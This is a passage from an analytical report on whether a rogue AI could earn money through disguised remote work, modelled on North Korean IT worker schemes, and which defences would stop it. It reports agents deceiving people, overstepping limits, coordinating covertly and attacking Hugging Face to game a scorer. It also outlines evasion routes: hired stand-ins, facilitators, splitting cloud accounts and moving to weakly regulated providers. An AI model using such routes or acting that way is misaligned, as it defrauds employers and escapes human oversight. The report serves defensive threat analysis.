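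Paying facilitators makes the lone agent's position worse. If competition pushed the price of some work down to the cost of running the model, an agent with the same running costs that gave facilitators 14 per cent of its earnings would get back only 86 cents for every dollar it spent. To break even, it would need clients to pay at least 16 per cent more than the running cost, or double if a facilitator took half. An agent could avoid the running costs by using hacked computers, but it would then be supporting itself by theft rather than by work alone.

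Companies seem to be moving money from freelancers to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks firms that were buying work on freelance platforms in early 2022, using spending records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

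Stevens estimates that for every dollar cut from spending on freelance platforms, the firms that had relied on them most spent only three cents more on AI, while a less reliant group spent 30 cents more. The real savings are probably smaller, because the records don't separate what firms paid engineers to make the AI useful. Some of the drop in freelance spending would also have happened anyway, because Stevens selected firms that were using freelancers in early 2022, and many of their projects must have ended by 2025.

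The losses also differ by type of work. Research summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) found that demand fell for writing and translation, most sharply for short jobs. Skilled workers in fields such as machine learning got more work, while novices in the same fields got less. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that web development's share of job posts on Upwork fell by about two percentage points in a year, while mobile development's share rose by slightly more. Web development is a large part of what the North Korean workers do, so an AI following their example might be entering a shrinking market.

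One reply is that pay may fall only slightly, at least at first. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an early study in which freelancers offering writing services got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5 per cent less, so their pay per job fell by about 3 per cent. Stevens cites payroll research in which employment fell sharply for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but wages changed little. If remote programming follows that pattern, jobs would be scarcer, but an agent that got one would still earn close to the old wage.

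That may not last. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that when clients and workers use the same AI tools, the shorter working time becomes the basis for the price. A client who knows an AI can do a job in ten minutes is unlikely to pay for a week's work.

Another reply is that some clients want a person they can trust, and will pay for one. Chin and colleagues think businesses still hire freelancers to set up systems and deliver finished products. Fixed-price projects that involved AI also had budgets about 52 per cent higher than comparable projects that didn't. Their research comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers work well together, though the numbers are plausible. Another comment on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicts that trust will come to depend on meeting in person,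 and that machines will pay people to attend meetings for them.

Clients who pay extra for a trustworthy person would be harder for a rogue AI to win, because they have more reason to check that there is one. The AI would have to hire or fake that person. Its best customers would probably be employers who haven't yet noticed that they could buy the same work from an AI company. That opportunity is probably temporary, though nobody knows how long those employers will take to notice.

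### Would an AI try to earn money?

METR sorts its evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Tests of AI agents are evidence about means, and the North Korean cases are evidence about opportunity. Neither is evidence about motive. The workers seek money because their managers set quotas and punish those who miss them, so their behavior can't be used to predict whether an AI would seek money if left alone.

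The most direct evidence is how agents have behaved when nobody told them to misbehave. METR's June report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is only moderately reassuring, because METR relied partly on incidents that companies chose to report, and its agreements let companies withdraw from the assessment unannounced. An agent that had successfully hidden its actions also wouldn't appear in the evidence.

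A break-in the following month fits the same pattern. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

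The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

These agents tried to get into a company's systems to get a better score, not to earn money or survive. That weakens the idea that an AI would need some grand ambition before it tried to do this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that training could give models a motive to seize computing power, because developers reward them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. An agent might try to earn money for the same reason if a task required something it had to buy, though METR's evidence contains no clear example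 of that.

A person could also supply the motive. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one person is enough to release a capable agent without safeguards. Someone has already tried something similar with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. An instruction to make as much money as possible would be enough to make an agent look for work. If its owner then lost control of it, or lost interest and left it running, the agent would be a rogue AI with an ordinary business goal.

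### From possible to likely

The table shows which part of the argument each fact supports or weakens.

| Fact | Part of the argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of North Koreans get paid under false identities | Hidden people get paid remote work | Strongly supports it |
| A state trains them, and their hosts rarely interfere | The step from these workers to an AI | Weakens it |
| At least ten companies hired Parekh, who had no state behind him | The step from these workers to an AI | Supports it slightly, since he used his own name |
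| False applicants kept getting offers after years of warnings | Employers judge what reaches them over a network | Supports it |
| Some founders expected Parekh to come to the office | Employers judge what reaches them over a network | Weakens it for permanent jobs |
| Stand-ins pass interviews with answers that others type | An AI can produce the same signals | Supports it, if a person does the talking |
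| Agents were poor at stealth in early 2026 | An AI can produce the same signals | Weakens it, though models have improved |
| Companies are replacing freelancers with AI | An AI can do the same work | Supports it |
| Companies are replacing freelancers with AI | A rogue AI could earn money this way | Weakens it, because lawful AI is cheaper |
| One discovery could expose many copies | A rogue AI could earn money this way | Weakens it for large groups |
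| METR knows of no real case of an agent seeking long-term power | Whether an AI would try | Makes it less likely, unless a person tells it to |

A single North Korean case would be enough to show that workers who hide their identities can get hired and paid, and thousands of cases make this more convincing. But we can't calculate a success rate from them, because most failed attempts left no record. Even if we knew the rate for human teams, it might not apply to an AI.

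The difference matters to an agent that has to cover its own costs. Suppose it costs $2,100 a month to run, gives 14 per cent of its pay to a facilitator and earns $55,000 from each employer over 6.9 months. It would clear about $33,000 per job before the cost of finding the next one. At the Nisos group's success rate, applications and stand-ins would cost roughly $8,000 per offer if a stand-in charged $20 an interview, leaving a profit of about $25,000 per job. If the agent succeeded a quarter as often, it would barely break even. If it succeeded a tenth as often, it would lose about $47,000 per job and run out of money despite being able to get hired.

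## Which defences have worked, and would they stop an AI?

A defence that fails to stop most North Korean workers might still bankrupt an AI agent with only a few weeks' savings. On the estimates above, an agent that got job offers a quarter as often as the North Korean teams would barely cover its costs. North Korea can absorb more failures because its workers are cheap and can send more applications.

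### Checks at hiring

Identity checks compare an applicant's documents, history and face with one another and with official records. In July 2025 the FBI advised employers to contact universities and former employers directly, and to keep images from the interview in case someone else turns up to do the work. Amazon's rejection of 1,800 applicants is probably the best evidence that screening catches people, though nobody knows how many it misses.

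These checks work better against invented or stolen identities than against identities lent by their owners. In a Georgia case, three Americans lent their names to overseas workers from 2019 to 2022, according to the Justice Department. An employer who looked them up would have found real Americans with real histories. CSIS wants South Korea to copy E-Verify, the American system for checking a new employee's details against government records. That would help catch mismatched details, but it would miss a worker using a willing lender's identity, because the lender's details match the records.

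A camera check is a bigger obstacle for an AI than for a North Korean programmer, who can at least appear on camera himself. Most of that difference disappears once the AI pays someone to appear for it.

The law also limits how employers can screen applicants. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a law firm's guide for employers, Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) warn that American companies may not single out applicants by accent, surname or apparent national origin, or demand more documents than the employment form requires. They recommend applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and relying on objective signs, such as documents that contradict each other. This is fairer, but it makes thorough checks more expensive because employers can't reserve them for the people they suspect.

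Dismissing a worker doesn't end the problem either. Welling and colleagues expect dismissed workers to reapply under new names, using what they learned about the company's systems and hiring process. An AI could share such knowledge with all its copies.

### Meeting in person

The FBI also recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting. By 2022, two of the Georgia defendants, Alexander Travis and Jason Salazar, had already taken drug tests on the workers' behalf. In October 2026 the FBI reported that workers were paying Americans to take urine tests and submit fingerprints (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

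The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States issued with ten allies in July, has the same difficulty. It urges freelance platforms to require in-person interviews, but also warns that workers increasingly use stand-ins even for in-person contact.

A drug test shows only that somebody turned up to take it. A stand-in can provide a urine sample without knowing anything about software, but would probably struggle to get through a week of work beside the team. Longer visits should therefore be much more effective, though nobody has measured how many false employees they expose. They are also impractical for small jobs, because no client will fly a freelancer in for a $200 project.

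In-person meetings would take away much of an AI's main advantage, its ability to copy itself. Twenty copies could do twenty jobs, but they would need enough people to appear at twenty companies, and the same person would have to appear each time at a given company.

### Company computers

Employers can make laptop farms harder to run by controlling where they send equipment. The FBI advises them to ship it only to the address on an employee's identity documents, and to ask for more proof if the employee wants it sent elsewhere. CSIS describes a cybersecurity company that, after disclosing an attempted infiltration in 2024, began checking fingerprints and had couriers hand over laptops only to someone with photo identification. CSIS doesn't report whether these measures have stopped anyone.

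They should at least stop one person from collecting parcels for a dozen strangers, but not a host who lends a name along with the address, as the Georgia defendants did. A team with ten laptops would therefore probably need ten willing people instead of one. An AI would face the same requirement as a programmer in China, since neither can accept a delivery in person in the United States.

After equipment is delivered, security staff can look for unauthorised remote-access software and logins from unlikely places. CrowdStrike's 320 incidents show that this finds some workers. In response, workers have disguised devices as common office hardware since May 2026, according to CrowdStrike (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). They also carelessly reused the same disguised device for several jobs, which gives an investigator a way to connect them. The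 FBI concluded that no single sign is enough and that employers need several kinds of check throughout the job. It also warned that crude filters would reject qualified applicants.

Some of the warning signs would fit an AI well. Platforms following the July alert would look for accounts that stay logged in unusually long or report implausibly high hours. But an agent with one job could keep ordinary working hours. Looking for AI-written code wouldn't help much either, because honest developers use the same models. An AI that kept to its assigned work would probably be about as hard to detect as a person.

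### Accounts and payments

Freelance platforms can catch people who use one identity document for several accounts, or whose payment account is in another name. Banks and payment companies close accounts they find suspicious. This can lead workers to change banks repeatedly, which the FBI suggests employers watch for.

There is good evidence that account closures hurt the workers. Greig reports that people hired by the workers have made threats in person against companies that removed their accounts. The workers would probably not have arranged this if new accounts were easy to get.

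Seizing the money works less well. According to the Justice Department, US authorities seized 29 accounts in connection with Kejia Wang's group and found only tens of thousands of dollars in total. The scheme had earned more than $5 million, so nearly all of the money was already gone.

Account checks would probably hinder an AI more than any other existing defence. An AI has no legal identity with which to open an account, and models struggled with financial companies' checks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. It could ask to be paid in cryptocurrency instead, but few ordinary employers pay that way, and the July alert lists such requests as a warning sign.

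### Raids and prosecutions

In March 2024 the United States began an initiative to find and close laptop farms. The first large result came in June 2025, when the Justice Department announced that investigators had searched 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers and 21 fraudulent websites. Eight of those searches took place in October 2024.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas, from Erick Prince, Oleksandr Didenko and the three Georgia defendants. Their schemes had affected more than 136 American companies and earned over $2.2 million. The announcement also included more than $15 million in seized cryptocurrency, but that came from hackers' thefts, so it isn't evidence that the authorities were recovering wages.

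In the next big operation, between 21 and 25 September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department (2026) announced the searches on 13 October, along with an indictment in Ohio, charges against 14 people and two arrests. Ten of the 14 are in China, two are Americans, and prosecutors haven't named the other two. The group allegedly used at least 25 stolen identities to hold jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019, and earned about $3 million. That is roughly $43,000 per company, a little below the averages in Christina Chapman's and Kejia Wang's cases.

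The Ohio indictment and the Texas searches may concern different groups. The department did not answer when Greig asked whether they were linked, and Texas Public Radio's *FBI raids North Texas homes for alleged role in North Korean laptop* (2026) reports that the authorities announced no arrests over the laptops seized in Texas.

The searches have found fewer devices per address over time:

| Search | Addresses | Devices seized | Devices per address |
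|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman's house, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 | More than 90 |
| Kejia Wang's group, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 | About 9 |
| Fourteen states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 | About 6.5 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 | Fewer than 5 |

The workers may have spread their laptops across more homes to lose fewer in each search, or investigators may have reached the largest farms first. Either way, the FBI now has to search many more homes to find the same number of laptops. The Texas figure also makes The Wall Street Journal's estimate of several dozen laptop farms in the whole country look too low.

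The Texas raids probably cost North Korea less than about $10.3 million, or 1 to 3 per cent of the official estimates of a year's revenue. That figure assumes that all 187 devices served current jobs, with one job per device, and that each job would have paid another $55,000. An FBI official said that each laptop "potentially represents one company", according to North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network used to penetrate* (2026). If the monthly exit rate is constant, a job already under way has as much left to pay, on average, as a new one. The true loss is probably smaller because some of the devices weren't laptops, some may have been idle, and the workers can look for other jobs.

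CrowdStrike helped with the raids but expected them to have only "a limited impact", mostly confined to the area where they took place. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* also reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived. CrowdStrike's assessment is fairly credible because the company would benefit from making the raids sound important. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Otto that each seizure still raises North Korea's costs by forcing it to rebuild. Both views can be right, but then the authorities would have to keep raiding to sustain the effect.

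If a rogue AI had only a few facilitators, one raid could shut down the whole operation. Prosecutors could also charge the facilitators under much the same law. The Ohio defendants face charges of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, none of which requires the client to be North Korean. Conspiracy might be harder to prove if the facilitator's only partner was software, because a conspiracy needs at least two people.

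### Sanctions

Sanctions bar Americans from dealing with people and companies on a government list, and give banks and cryptocurrency exchanges a reason to block them. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned six people and two entities, including Amnokgang, a company that manages IT workers, over the IT worker schemes. On 28 October it added ten people and a North Korean company, First Financial and Technical Development Center. Two of the ten were Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, each accused of laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for Amnokgang. Australia announced its own sanctions a week before the October round.

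Being on the sanctions list doesn't seem to put an organisation out of business. Treasury sanctioned a North Korean company called Alis in 2024. In October 2026 it named a senior Alis employee, Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a delegation in Russia and has sent home at least $500,000 since 2024, according to Greig. CSIS finds that sanctions and prosecutions have hurt the schemes without fundamentally disrupting them, and that new methods have repeatedly appeared soon after new sanctions.

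Sanctions may do more good through their effect on employers. Welling and colleagues explain that a company can face penalties for paying a North Korean even if it didn't know whom it was paying, so it has a reason to find out. An employer that accidentally hired a rogue AI would not break sanctions law unless the money went to somebody on the sanctions list. The government could list a cryptocurrency wallet that an AI used, but the AI could open another in seconds, so sanctions would probably constrain it less than any of the other defences would.

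### Has enforcement reduced the business?

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that IT workers earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023. This is weak evidence that law enforcement worked, because most of the coordinated American raids came later and the estimates are too rough for a small change to mean much. The team's 2025 figure covers all overseas labour, so it doesn't measure how that year's raids affected IT workers' earnings.

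Some workers also shifted towards Europe, where oversight was weaker, as American enforcement intensified in the second half of 2024, according to CSIS. They used multiple false identities to register on local job sites in countries including Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom, and applied to defence contractors and government-related organisations. But North Koreans had already been working for European employers for years, including the Serbian company that hired Jong Pong Ju in 2021. Without counts from before and after, we can't tell how much lost American income the move replaced. An AI could apply in every country from the start, though it would need facilitators wherever employers wanted a local address.

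Nobody has measured whether prison sentences deter people from becoming facilitators. A direct measure would compare the share of people who refuse recruiters before and after a well-publicised sentence. Facilitators' pay could be an indirect measure, because people who fear prison should demand more money. The three Georgia defendants received about $59,000 between them, or 4.6 per cent of the $1.28 million their scheme earned. Travis, who was in the US Army at the time, got most of the $59,000. Other facilitators' shares depended too much on the work they did to show whether pay is rising.

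According to the FBI's October 2026 notice, the workers now pay Americans for a growing range of services and discuss where to find people under financial stress. The schemes have probably become more expensive to run, but they are still finding recruits.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to distinguish people from AIs online without having to spot fake photographs. A government or another trusted organisation would check that someone is a real person and issue them a single digital credential. The holder could prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so the websites and the issuer couldn't track the holder by combining their records.

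The proposal relies on AI still being unable to appear in person as a human or break modern cryptography. An AI with a thousand invented identities would have no credentials. Stolen personal details would also be much less useful. The workers Christina Chapman helped, for example, would have needed to steal the owners' credentials as well, or persuade the owners to take part.

Unfortunately, the North Korean schemes are good at persuading owners. Brokers in Ukraine already sell verified accounts cheaply, and a credential shows only that a person vouched for an account, not that the same person is using it. Credentials would still limit the damage, because each lender could support only one account per website. But if a website banned a lender's credential, the lender might also lose the chance to work there honestly, without having had a trial.

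Critics worry that credentials would end the online anonymity that matters a great deal to dissidents and whistleblowers. Using a different pseudonym on each platform is a serious answer to this, but it also protects people who lend their credentials, because ten platforms couldn't compare records and discover that the same person was supposedly working full-time on all of them.

Credentials could also shut people out. Around 850 million people have no official identification, according to a World Bank estimate, and many others can't easily travel to an office. Supporters reply that there could be several issuers with different requirements, and that websites could keep credentials optional. But once most clients prefer freelancers who have a credential, freelancers may effectively need one even on websites that don't require it.

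### Identification for AI agents

Another approach is to give each running instance of an AI system an identifier, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up relevant information about it. If the identifier also led to a responsible person or company, a seller could no longer escape a bad reputation by changing its name.

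A rogue AI would carry no identifier or a false one, so agent identifiers help against it only if websites refuse software without them. To do that, websites must be able to tell software from people. Agent identifiers therefore work best alongside personhood credentials, so that every account needs either a person or a registered agent behind it. A rogue AI could still rent a person's account, but it could no longer openly offer its services as an unregistered agent.

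A register of agents could expose what their users buy, read or ask about. It might also favour large AI companies over hobbyists who run open models at home. Designers can reduce both problems by keeping the user's name out of the identifier and requiring an identifier only when an agent takes payments or signs contracts. A rogue AI that needs an income would still face that requirement.

### Customer checks by sellers of computing power

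North Korean workers need very little computing power, but an AI can't run without it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies verify their largest AI customers, much as banks check who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

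Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with people training powerful new models, which takes far more computing than an agent doing freelance work would use. A rule that applied only to spending above $1,000 a month wouldn't cover an agent using the cheap model from the break-even estimates. It would cover one spending $2,100 a month on the middling model, unless the agent split this among three accounts in different names.

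A cloud company could check every customer instead, but then students and small developers would have to identify themselves to rent a server for an afternoon. People without accepted documents might not be able to rent one. Lighter checks for small customers would address most of these objections, but a self-supporting agent would look like a small customer too.

The company could also ask for identification only when an account runs an AI model continuously and pays in a way that hides the customer's identity. Most customers would then avoid the check, though some honest ones would still face it because they also run models continuously and pay privately. An agent could get around the check by moving to a company abroad with weaker ones, as the workers moved towards Europe. It could also have a facilitator rent the server, but the facilitator would then control both the agent's wages and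 the computer it runs on.
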